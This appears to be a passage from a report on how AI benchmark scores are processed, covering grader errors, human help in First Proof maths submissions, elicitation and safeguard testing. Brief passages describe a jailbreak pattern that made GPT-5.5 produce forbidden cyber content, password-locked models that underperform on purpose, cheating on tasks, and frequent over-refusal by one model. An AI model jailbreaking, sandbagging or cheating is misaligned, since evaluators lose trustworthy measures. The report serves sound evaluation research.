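In the example, the corrected score is (0.56 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.85 = 60%. The denominator approaches zero as the grader gets closer to guessing, so with a poor grader, small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the corrected score.

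Comparisons between models need more care, because a grader may judge one model's style of answer more accurately than another's. Suppose two models each get 60 answers right, and the grader misses 10% of the first model's right answers but only 2% of the second's. The reported scores will be 56 for the first model and about 61 for the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators not to apply the same error rates to several models without justification.

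A model grader can agree well with people overall and still bias a comparison between two systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a student who tests whether a plain-writing mode improves a chatbot. A model grader's marks show no difference between the two versions on 60 items, and they agree well with the student's own marks (a coefficient of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). But answer length biases the grader's marks differently for the two versions. After a correction based on 15 randomly chosen, human-marked items from each version, the results show that the plain-writing mode helps.

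### Errors stored as verdicts

Sometimes the grading software fails and records a result anyway. Berriche and colleagues found that the evaluation code for the SecEval benchmark limited output to five tokens, while the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request therefore returned an error message. The code then searched the error messages for option letters, a few of which happened to match the key, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

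A score of 0.3% for a leading model is at least suspicious. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a failure that was much harder to notice. The paper's system searches for proofs of an open problem about error-correcting codes. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, check each claimed proof, and all three must approve it. If a checker's reply is unreadable or its connection fails, the system stores "not approved", just as it does when a checker finds a mistake.

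The checkers produced 36 reviews of 12 claimed proofs, and the system accepted none of the proofs. Ten of the reviews contained no judgement, because the software could not read a structured answer from Claude in eight cases and the request to the model failed with an API error in the other two. As a result, 10 of the 12 proofs could not have been accepted, regardless of their mathematics. The runs still finished normally, and the record looked the same as it would after a unanimous rejection.

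The errors probably did not change the outcome, since the OpenAI checker approved none of the 12 proofs and one rejection was enough to block a proof. But the final result alone could not have shown this. The safeguard also blocked three proposed solutions to the open problem that Google's checker approved and the OpenAI checker rejected. A system with only Google's checker would have reported all three as solutions. No expert has ruled on them, so it isn't certain that the rejections were right.

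Xu and colleagues suggest storing "no verdict" separately from "rejected" and raising an error at once whenever a decision includes a missing verdict. The evaluator could then fix the fault and rerun the checker on the same proof.

Changing the denominator can't fix a fault like this. On another of the cybersecurity tests, the code could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 outputs, and both were correct. The model scored 100% when the code excluded unreadable outputs and 0.2% when it counted them as failures. With a standardised prompt and better extraction, it scored 70.9%.

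### What to disclose about grading

Publishing the extraction code is better than describing the rule, because descriptions are often incomplete or wrong. Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they examined from the documentation alone. In one test, the model was instructed to put its answer on the last line, but the code took the last matching answer anywhere in the text. The two rules disagreed on 30% of the outputs from which at least one of them extracted an answer. Evaluators should also report the parse rate for each model and how they counted unreadable outputs. If they save the original outputs, others can apply a different rule without running the model again.

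Readers need to know a model grader's name, version, prompt and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document each change they make to a scoring guide after seeing early outputs, along with its effect on the results.

Evaluators should estimate the grader's error rate from a random sample of answers marked by people, and report right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right separately for each model. The sample need not be huge. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a language model's technical report, compared pattern matching and a model grader with human judgement on 1,200 answers, 100 from each dataset for each of three models.

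If anyone rechecked results by hand, the report should disclose who did it and whether they knew which model wrote the answers. It should also state how many passes and failures they read, and how many of each they overturned. In the example above, the developer would publish both the 56 and the 62, and report that its own staff read all 44 failures and none of the 56 passes.

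## Human hints, selection and editing

Human intervention here means any act by a person, after the task is set, that changes an answer or decides which answer to grade. Rechecking grades does not count, because it leaves the answers as they are. How much of the answer the person supplies depends partly on when they intervene, as the date test shows.

| Moment | Example | What the person supplies |
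|---|---|---|
| Restating the task | "Count only one of the two end dates" | A reading of the question |
| Hinting during the work | "Try adding up the months" | A method |
| Asking for clarification | "How many days did you count in March?" | The place of a possible mistake |
| Choosing among outputs | Picking 261 from 262, 261 and 260 | A judgement about which is right |
| Correcting | Changing 262 to 261 | The answer |
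| Polishing | Changing "261 days in all" to "261 days" | Nothing that affects correctness |

Real cases are harder to sort, because a question can carry a hint and a correction can look like polishing.

### The first round of First Proof

First Proof is a project by 11 mathematicians to find out whether AI systems can solve research questions on their own. On 5 February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten questions from the mathematicians' own research. They had a proof of each question that was roughly five pages or less and had never appeared online. The proofs stayed encrypted until the end of 13 February, and anyone could try the questions until then.

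The project's website defined a solution as a proof that an AI produces autonomously. It said that "the AI should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of the problem. The organisers said that participants should ideally share complete transcripts. But they regarded the round as an experiment, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), their report on the next round, says that they did not enforce rules or grade solutions in the earlier one.

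In their own tests of public models, Abouzaid and colleagues gave each system one try at a question, with no follow-up and no rerun, although they expected that they could get better answers by interacting with it. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models wrote confident proofs for every problem, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 turned out to exist already.

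OpenAI and Google DeepMind both claimed more, with about five and six problems solved. People played very different parts in the two efforts.

### Restating the task

Restating a task may add no more than a definition. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports how two versions of Google DeepMind's mathematics agent did on the ten FirstProof questions. One version misinterpreted problem 5 because it read the term "slice filtration" in an archaic sense. A sentence giving the modern meaning might have prevented this without revealing anything about the proof, but the team had copied the questions into the prompt unchanged. Experts agreed that the wording was ambiguous, so the mistake is weak evidence about the agent's mathematical ability.

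A person can also restate a task to remove distractions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests an AI proof checker on Aletheia's two answers to problem 7, one invalid and one valid. The invalid answer contained a first proof with a well-hidden error and a second proof that relied on it. Before the test, the researchers deleted the second proof and added a condition that specialists take for granted in this problem, that the groups are linear. Otherwise the checker might have objected to the missing condition, or to something in the second proof, and never reached the real error.

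This is a reasonable way to study whether a checker can find one particular error. But the edits also narrowed where the checker had to look, so a success on the shortened text would be weaker evidence that it could find the error in the original.

Mathematicians did much of the restating in First Proof before anyone set the task. They extracted most of the questions from larger works, which Abouzaid and colleagues say took significant effort, and kept only those that an AI system could reformulate from a one-page statement. This preparation gave nobody an advantage, since every participant received the same questions, but it limits what a success means. A system that proves a lemma hasn't shown that it could have identified the lemma as worth proving.

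### Hints during the work

OpenAI ran an internal model, still in training, on all ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that "appeared fruitful in earlier attempts".

If the model had come up with the strategy, the person supplied only the judgement that it deserved another try. That judgement can still raise the success rate a lot. Suppose a model picks one of eight strategies at random, only one of them can work, and the model completes the proof in half of its attempts with that one. An unaided attempt then succeeds one time in 16, or about 6%, while an attempt succeeds half the time if somebody tells the model which strategy to use. Without the hint, the model would need about 11 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, and somebody would still have to recognise the successful proof.

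The hints also make it harder to tell how much the model improved during the week. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that it solved problems 9 and 10 at the start and at least three more as training continued, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. He described watching it "get tangibly smarter day by day". Training may well explain most of the improvement, but later versions could also have benefited from strategies that people had noticed in earlier versions' attempts. Running the earliest version with the same hints, or the last one without them, would have shown how much training and the hints each contributed.

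The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers did not keep clear records of their transcripts. OpenAI later published prompt patterns and examples meant to simulate what its staff had done by hand. These give an idea of the kind of help involved, but they can't establish what a person told the model before it solved problem 4. According to The Stack, OpenAI also claimed to have found a technique that would produce similar results without human intervention, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

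### Is a proof still autonomous after a referee's question?

For some attempts, OpenAI's staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it. The company said this was to make the reasoning easier to verify.

Feng and colleagues discuss whether a proof is still autonomous if it comes out of an exchange in which a person questions the model about it. Human authors routinely answer referees' questions, and the team thinks such a proof could still count as autonomous, at least if the full transcript is available and observers agree that the person's words contain no mathematical ideas. But finding the weak points in a proof at this level takes an expert, so the exchange requires one. The team avoided the problem by asking Aletheia nothing, even about passages that the team's own readers did not understand.

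Whether a person who questions a model's proof contributes mathematics depends on the question. Aletheia's flawed proof for problem 7 relied on the claim that if a space has a symmetry that moves every point and, applied twice, puts every point back, then its Euler characteristic, a number that describes its overall shape, must be even. That claim rested on a multiplication rule that is valid only under certain finiteness assumptions, which the proof never established. A referee who asked "Why does this space meet the finiteness assumptions?" would have offered no idea for a new proof, but would have shown the model exactly which step had failed and why, which is the expert's main contribution.

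The dispute over problem 8 was milder. Five of the seven experts who read the team's preferred proof rated it correct. None found an error, but most thought parts of it vague, and two considered it incomplete. One doubt was about a step that smooths a surface around its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along its edges. The request "Please give more detail on this step" would have given the model no information except that a reader wanted more, and a good reply might have settled the disagreement.

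Both requests look like ordinary requests for clarification. One way to measure how much information such a request reveals is to compare it with a general request sent for every proof, good or bad. Aletheia's set-up happened to include a general request, a fixed prompt that told a Gemini model to check each candidate proof, label it correct, wrong or fixable, and rewrite the fixable ones in full. The model labelled the flawed proof of problem 7 fixable and revised it, but experts still found the result critically flawed. The revision probably failed for lack of information about where to look, which a well-aimed question from an expert would have supplied.

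An evaluator can also grade the first version before anyone asks for clarification. If it passes, the clarification only makes it easier to read. If it fails and the revised version passes, the person contributed to the success. In both cases, the raw score uses the first complete output.

A proof that passes only after an expert asks a specific question is better described as the model's work under expert review. Producing such proofs is a valuable ability, since much mathematical work goes through expert review anyway, but First Proof set out to measure a different one, whether AI systems can solve research questions "without an expert in the loop".

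### Choosing among outputs

For some problems, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. If the person choosing can recognise a correct proof, the success rate can approach pass@k. Feng and colleagues read First Proof's rules as allowing experts to pick the best of many solutions, but warn that this offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI's capability.

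They did a small amount of it themselves. Aletheia ran on two different Gemini base models, as agents A and B, and the team named one preferred solution for each problem. Neither agent returned an answer to problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. Experts judged the others as follows:

| Problem | Agent A | Agent B | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted | Correct |
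| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, with 2 of 7 experts dissenting | Correct, with 2 of 7 experts dissenting |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Total correct | 4 | 5 | 6 |

So the headline score of six out of ten comes from running two agents and choosing between their answers. Picking one of the two answers at random for each problem would give an average score of 4.5. If the disputed proof of problem 8 doesn't count, each agent solved four problems and together they solved five.

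Feng and colleagues say that their choice between the two agents' answers "admittedly draws upon our own expertise". That expertise seems to have added less than the totals imply. Either answer would have been acceptable for problems 2, 9 and 10. On problem 5, nobody read agent B's answer until after the deadline, so the team could put forward only agent A's. The choice could therefore have affected the result only on problems 7 and 8.

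The team emailed its solutions and first choices to the organisers 52 minutes before the official proofs came out, so it couldn't have used those proofs in choosing. The email listed agent A's answer to problem 7 as incorrect and agent B's as probably incorrect, but agent B's turned out to be correct. It listed both answers to problem 8 as correct, but the experts later downgraded agent A's. Feng and colleagues say the first choices in the email lead to the same six solutions as the final assessment. The team therefore seems to have picked the better answer for both problems, without knowing that it had solved problem 7 or that its two answers to problem 8 differed in quality.

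The email also shows that quick expert judgements can be unreliable. It listed agent A's answer to problem 10 as incorrect because of a miscommunication, and the experts later preferred that answer to agent B's. At least two academic mathematicians gave the final verdict on each problem, and the team asked for more opinions when the first experts were unsure. Some of the mathematicians were partly affiliated with Google.

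Selecting outputs can also become a form of hinting if the person gives the chosen outputs back to the model. Two researchers on the Aletheia paper, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, did this separately for problem 10, which asks for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. They generated several answers with the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model, chose the two strongest, and had the model compare and combine them. The result was theoretically more efficient than the official human solution and matched agent A's, with much less computing than Aletheia used. The researchers apparently contributed no mathematics, but the team still described the effort as "not strictly autonomous".

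### Correcting and polishing

A lenient grader can have much the same effect as a human editor. First Proof's definition of a solution required citations with precise statement numbers. Feng and colleagues counted a proof as correct if it would be publishable after minor revisions, and they acknowledged that many of Aletheia's proofs don't meet the citation requirement. For problem 2, they supplied the two missing statement numbers in a comment and called the rest of the proof flawless. A grader who applied the requirement literally would fail the original proof but pass it with those two numbers added.

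Larger edits can make it unclear whether the model or a person finished the proof. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five new results in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, that they obtained with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. They describe the original outputs for the first four as essentially correct. People fixed misattributed theorems, imprecise citations and small errors, and worked out steps labelled "immediate" in the model's text.

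The fifth proof was much longer, and the original output was incomplete. It had the right structure and most of the technical detail, but the model had only indicated some arguments and used terms before defining them. The two mathematicians reorganised it and made those arguments precise to produce a full proof. In their abstract, they credit AI systems with "key ideas and proofs for five new results", which fits the first four better than the fifth. A strict grader of the original outputs would probably have passed four. This isn't an 80% success rate, because the authors also chose which outputs to publish.

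Acuaviva and Acuaviva put the original outputs on their project website, so other mathematicians can compare them with the edited versions. Without the originals, readers of the fifth proof would have to trust the authors' description of their edits.

Rewriting an AI system's entire output need not affect its score if the grader checks the original. For example, an AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean proof was hard for people to read, so a person wrote it up in ordinary mathematical prose. The write-up, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, says that ChatGPT supplied a large fraction of the words.

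*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) also records that its author checked everything by hand. But the claim that an AI solved the problem autonomously rests on the Lean proof, whose correctness doesn't depend on how the author or ChatGPT described it.

In their earlier paper on the agent Aletheia, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that people wrote the final versions of all the research papers based on its work, including one whose mathematical content they attribute entirely to the agent. They argue that authors are accountable for everything in a paper, and that only people can bear that accountability. The published text of these papers is therefore poor evidence of what the agent produced, and assessing the agent requires its original output.

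OpenAI's process for First Proof is harder to classify. Its staff "facilitated a back-and-forth" between the internal model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. Formatting only polishes a proof, but verification can lead to corrections. Any corrections came from the two models together if staff passed every message along unchanged, but staff were also steering the proof if they decided which of ChatGPT's objections to pass on.

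### Comparing the two submissions

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | Successive versions of a model in training | Two agents with different base models |
| Hints | Sometimes, from earlier attempts | None |
| Requests to clarify | For some attempts, after expert feedback | None |
| Checking and formatting | Exchanges with ChatGPT | One fixed prompt to a Gemini model |
| Human choice | Best of a few attempts, for some problems | One of two agents' answers |
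| Problems claimed | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8 (disputed), 9, 10 |

On 14 February, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six solutions had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI dropped problem 2 from the list after reading the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, and now puts the number at "at least five".

Together the two companies claimed solutions to eight of the ten problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* compares this with the public's three and gives possible reasons for the gap. The companies may have had better unreleased models or better harnesses, or their answers may have relied on undisclosed help from mathematicians.

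Public models also solved problems 9 and 10 from OpenAI's list in a single try, and Aletheia also solved problem 5 without any human help in generating the proof. These three problems were evidently within reach of AI systems in early 2026, regardless of what OpenAI's staff did. Problems 4 and 6 appear only on OpenAI's list, so the claim that an AI could solve them rests on a process that included hints, expert feedback and human selection. OpenAI says this process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

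Some critics were harsher. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay by First Proof organiser Tamara Kolda, appeared with an introductory note in which the newsletter's editor called OpenAI's input "strictly against the rules of the project". The charge is a little strong, since the organisers enforced no rules, but a proof that depended on an expert's mathematical comments would fail the website's definition of a solution. Lauren Williams, another organiser, asked in Scientific American how anyone could separate the AI's share of the work from the human share. The second round largely avoided that difficulty by giving each system one try under a fixed protocol.

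### An enzyme and a formula

The same problems arise in other sciences, often with less documentation. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a repeating pattern of DNA beside the enzyme's gene. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in around 21 hours. Earlier research had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic's claim concerned the pattern next to it.

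Anthropic said Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the prompt asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. That would tell the agents what kind of enzyme to look for but not what would make one interesting. A prompt that also mentioned repeating DNA near the gene would have supplied much of the finding, so the exact wording matters. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the scientists did not describe their precise prompts.

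The search picked out 3,500 enzymes, and a further step reduced them to the 20 most compelling. This narrowing was part of the system's work if agents did it, but if scientists did it, they helped decide which candidates received attention. People carried out the laboratory experiments, which have not yet established what the system does.

The public dispute was mostly about whether Anthropic had trained its models on another group's unpublished findings. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years without publishing their findings. For three of those years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with it in the process. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained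 Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV notes there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

If Mestre's suspicion were right, the help would have come before the task was set, so it would not count as human intervention in the sense used here. It would be more like a leaked answer key, and would damage the claim more than a hint in the prompt. If he is wrong, Claude found the pattern independently. Mestre could still have found it first, but that would affect who gets credit for the discovery, not the evidence of what Claude can do.

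Kolda encountered a milder version of this problem when two public AI systems solved her First Proof question using a published technique that neither cited. Her own solution had not used that technique. She suspected a common source only because the two answers were so similar, and she had to find it herself.

A summary of an AI-assisted result may reveal little about human help, as a physics example shows. In one sentence on its First Proof page, OpenAI mentions a collaboration on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 proposed a candidate formula, an internal model proved it formally, and the human authors verified it. The sentence leaves out what the physicists gave GPT-5.2 beforehand and whether they had rejected other candidates. It would be equally true whether the model started from a bare question or from a page of worked examples that already suggested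 the pattern.

Human selection can be just as easy to overlook when an AI system writes whole papers. Suppose a developer generates 20 papers, its staff submit the three they consider best, and reviewers accept one. The developer can truthfully announce that an AI-written paper passed peer review. But a reader told only that one of three submissions was accepted would probably overestimate the system, because the staff had set aside 17 papers they thought weaker.

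### Reasons to hide or overstate AI's part

Researchers may have a reason to play down AI's help. Acuaviva and Acuaviva argue that if mathematicians value a theorem less because AI contributed to it, and undisclosed help is hard to detect, researchers who disclose that help will lose out to those who hide it. The pressure to hide it is greatest early in a career, when a few results can decide a job or a grant. Some researchers may keep their best ideas away from AI for fear of losing the credit if it makes the decisive step.

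Their remedy is to judge a theorem by its correctness, novelty, significance and clarity, regardless of how its authors found it, while still requiring them to be open about the process. They have a stake in this, since their own five results would benefit. The standard seems sensible for mathematics journals, but a capability evaluation can't disregard how a theorem was found, because that is what the evaluator wants to measure.

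AI developers have the opposite incentive. After Anthropic's announcement, shares in companies that develop gene-editing technology fell, although nobody had shown that the new system could edit genes. Anthropic is expected to go public at a valuation that The Irish Times puts at up to $2 trillion. A report that biologists had found a promising DNA pattern with Claude's help might have attracted much less attention.

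Feng and colleagues point out that only a handful of experts can properly judge the novelty and significance of most mathematical results, and say that this has let misinformation about AI-generated mathematics spread in the popular media. To remedy this, they propose interaction cards and levels of autonomy. Google DeepMind also gains from a paper with "autonomously" in its title, but that paper reports each agent's results separately, so readers can see that the combined total of six comes from agents that scored four and five.

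Disclosure can also expose companies to criticism. The editor who accused OpenAI of breaking First Proof's rules based the accusation on OpenAI's own description of its hints. If the company had given the same hints but published only the finished proofs, he would have had much less to object to.

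## When the processed score is the right one to report

Someone who wants a working program or cyberattack from a model can try again after a failure, keep the best of several results and fix one that is nearly right. A score based on single, unaided attempts therefore understates what they can get, and an assessment of what people could do with the model, particularly what harm they could do, should allow for these extra steps. This is the main argument for publishing a processed score, and its strength depends on which steps were used and who would be using the model.

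METR made an early version of the argument in its 2024 guidelines for elicitation, which give several reasons for not testing a model exactly as it comes. A thief, an employee or anyone who downloads an openly released model could train it further. Once a model is widely deployed, many users will try many prompts and tools, and nobody can put a firm limit on what they will find. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide if the evaluator tries to bring that ability out.

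### Where the argument runs out

Outside a test, people have no hidden grader whose verdict they can use to decide whether to retry. They may be able to check an output some other way, but how reliably depends on the field. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. A novice who asks for a laboratory protocol usually can't tell a sound one from a flawed one by reading it, so 50 attempts would help them little more than one, even if several were right. Failed attempts can also have consequences. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, so a test that allows restarts without penalty can overstate what the same attacker would manage against a live target.

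Even a good check may cost money. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, then

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5. If a program can check the outputs for free, a success costs $250 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. If an expert has to spend an hour on each output at $200 an hour, a success costs $10,250. OpenAI makes the same point about severity in its guidance for outside evaluators, where it says a low success rate can still matter if the attacker in question could pay for repeated attempts.

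When an expert corrects the output, the result also reflects the expert's skill. It may be a fair guide to what a team of specialists could do with the model, but a very poor guide to what a beginner could do.

### Would this person have this step?

These limits suggest a working test for any processed score: would the person the claim is about have this step, and at what cost?

| Step | A company using the product | An attacker with time and money |
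|---|---|---|
| Several attempts and a vote | Yes, if it pays for them | Yes |
| A check that the output works | If it already has tests | Often for software, rarely without a laboratory in biology |
| The hidden grader's verdict | No | No |
| An expert's corrections | If it employs the expert | Only if an expert takes part |
| A version without refusal training | Rarely | Possibly, after theft or further training |
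| Hard tasks dropped from the count | No | No |

In the date test, the 73% passes for a company that will pay for the extra attempts, but the 76% fails for everyone, because users can't make a question go away by removing it from the denominator. (Removing it may still be right if the question was faulty, but then the reason lies in the test and has nothing to do with what users can do.)

The answers can change after publication. Users discover better prompts, attempts get cheaper, and someone may steal a model that was secure when the evaluator tested it. If an assessment of danger is meant to hold for a year, evaluators have to guess which steps people will be able to use by the end of that year. This is a reason to include steps that only a few people can use today.

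### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's guidance sorts evaluators' claims into three types: capability elicitation, comparison and safeguard performance. A score that suits one type of claim can be wrong for another.

When an evaluation is meant to show that a system can do a certain kind of task, OpenAI wants it to use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget "a capable user would reasonably use". Under this standard, which is close to the availability test, the suitable score is usually a processed one. OpenAI gives the example of its own simulated hacking exercises, on which GPT-5.5 did better when the harness summarised long interactions. Testing without that feature would have missed some of the model's ability.

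Even an elicited score can understate what a model can do. In a hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound. A larger budget would presumably have produced a higher score, so a score like this means little unless the budget is reported with it.

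A claim that one model beats another needs the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness for both, though OpenAI also accepts a fixed set of harnesses that the evaluator chose in advance. The comparison can use raw scores, or processed scores if every model had the same processing. OpenAI's example is METR's time horizon. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to new evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models. OpenAI also suggests its own Codex CLI as a shared harness for coding agents. Its code is open, but OpenAI builds it for its own models, so it may suit them better than a rival's.

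When a claim is about safeguards, the attacker takes the extra steps, and they lower the score. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. If an attacker rewrites a blocked request 100 times and each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one will get through 63% of the time. Real attackers can do better than rewording at random. AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content for all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn. A test with simple prompts would have supported only the claim that the safeguards resist simple prompts. OpenAI also warns that a tester with too large a budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

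### Which failures should an evaluator repair?

Besides asking for good tools, METR's 2024 guidelines tell the evaluator to look at why a model failed and to treat some failures as if they had not happened.

A failure is "spurious" if a little training, a better harness or a bug fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly any set of tasks. METR's examples include a harness that cuts off the instructions, a model that submits without checking its answer with plenty of budget left, and a model that refuses on ethical grounds. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on others. An example is a model that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

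The evaluator first improves the model and harness on a separate set of practice tasks. On the actual test, real failures count as failures. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator may fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

Counting refusals as successes gives a generous estimate. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20. Its score would then be 70%. If the evaluator trained the model not to refuse, and it solved those 20 tasks at the same rate as the other 80, the score would be 62.5%. A rerun is better evidence, and it is often possible for refusals.

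METR deliberately biased the procedure towards higher scores. Evaluators may not use their discretion over reruns and exclusions to lower the total score, and they may rerun a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or if people also find the task easier than before. These rules suit a test for danger, where the worry is that a developer will explain away its model's successes. They would be indefensible in an advertisement. They would also distort a comparison between models unless every model had the same treatment, and even then the evaluator's skill at spotting fixable failures would affect the ranking.

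METR described the recommendations as reasoned guesses. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected. It proposed checks, including having a second team try to beat the first team's score and testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to perform below its ability unless given a password. If the procedure works, locking the model shouldn't change its score.

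The central idea has since become fairly conventional. OpenAI now calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure and asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, the interface many customers use. STREAM, a proposed standard for model reports, has a criterion on elicitation. METR has also changed its own practice in one respect. It now counts cheating as failure, which can lower a score.

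### Scores before and after safeguards

METR's handling of refusals is the part of its approach that differs most from what a customer sees. In a deployed system, refusals can come from the model's training or from classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and outputs. Either can cause a failure on a task the model could do.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 paper by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should test dangerous capabilities both before and after adding safeguards. A low score with safeguards might mean that the model knows little, or that it knows a lot and refuses. In the second case, only the safeguards prevent misuse, and an attacker may find a way round them. A high score without safeguards does not show whether the public can access any of that ability.

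Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now old. They used WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that are mild enough not to trigger filters, as a stand-in for tests without safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% right. When the questions were rewritten as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1, like the Claude and Gemini models in the study, complied with fewer than 15%. The compliance test alone would have singled out GPT-4o without measuring how much it knew, and the knowledge test alone would not have separated it from o1. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for classifying the models (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) were arbitrary. A question set is also only a rough proxy for the ability to make a weapon.

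Developers' reporting at the time was patchy. OpenAI published results for o1 from before and after safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term or giving results for the finished models. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Alibaba gave basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5. Meta wrote one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

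By 2026 Anthropic was reporting results both with and without full safety training for at least some tests. In July, it reported that a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of running an autonomous influence campaign, and that the fully trained model refused the tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the helpful-only variant as having reduced safety training and ranks it slightly below Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models in that test. This result is useful evidence about the model's training, but it would be a misleading estimate of how often the public product complies.

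OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state which safeguards were on, whether refusals affected the results and, if so, how many samples they compromised. The count is essential because a model that scores 40% with no refusals is very different from one that scores 40% while refusing 50 of 100 tasks.

### What "with fallback" means

Some systems now hand a blocked request to another model. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 58. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* also uses the label "Default Fallback". When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Opus 5.5, an older model can answer it, either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 according to *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* (Blake, 2026). Most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8, according to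 Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The 58 is therefore the score of a system that can draw on more than one model, and the label doesn't show how much the older models contributed.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5, the first model with this mechanism, had about 8% of tasks across the index rerouted to Opus 4.8. Anthropic put the figure for ordinary use at under 5% of sessions. Most of the rerouted tasks were science questions, which are probably more common in benchmarks than in daily use.

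On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the combined score was 53%, with 9% of the questions rerouted. Opus 4.8 alone scored a little under 46%. If it did equally well on the rerouted questions, it supplied about 4 of the 53 points. Fable 5 without classifiers would then have scored between 49% (if it had failed every rerouted question) and 58% (if it had solved them all).

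Another testing company, Vals AI, publishes a second score that counts a task as failed if a fallback model helped with it. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company added the fallback because Fable 5 refused so often, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. The table combines figures from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), its July results for Opus 5 (2026), and the Fable 5 scores in The Batch newsletter's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

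| Model and test | With fallback | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA-Diamond | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 81.3% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (a composite) | 75.1% | 74.9% |

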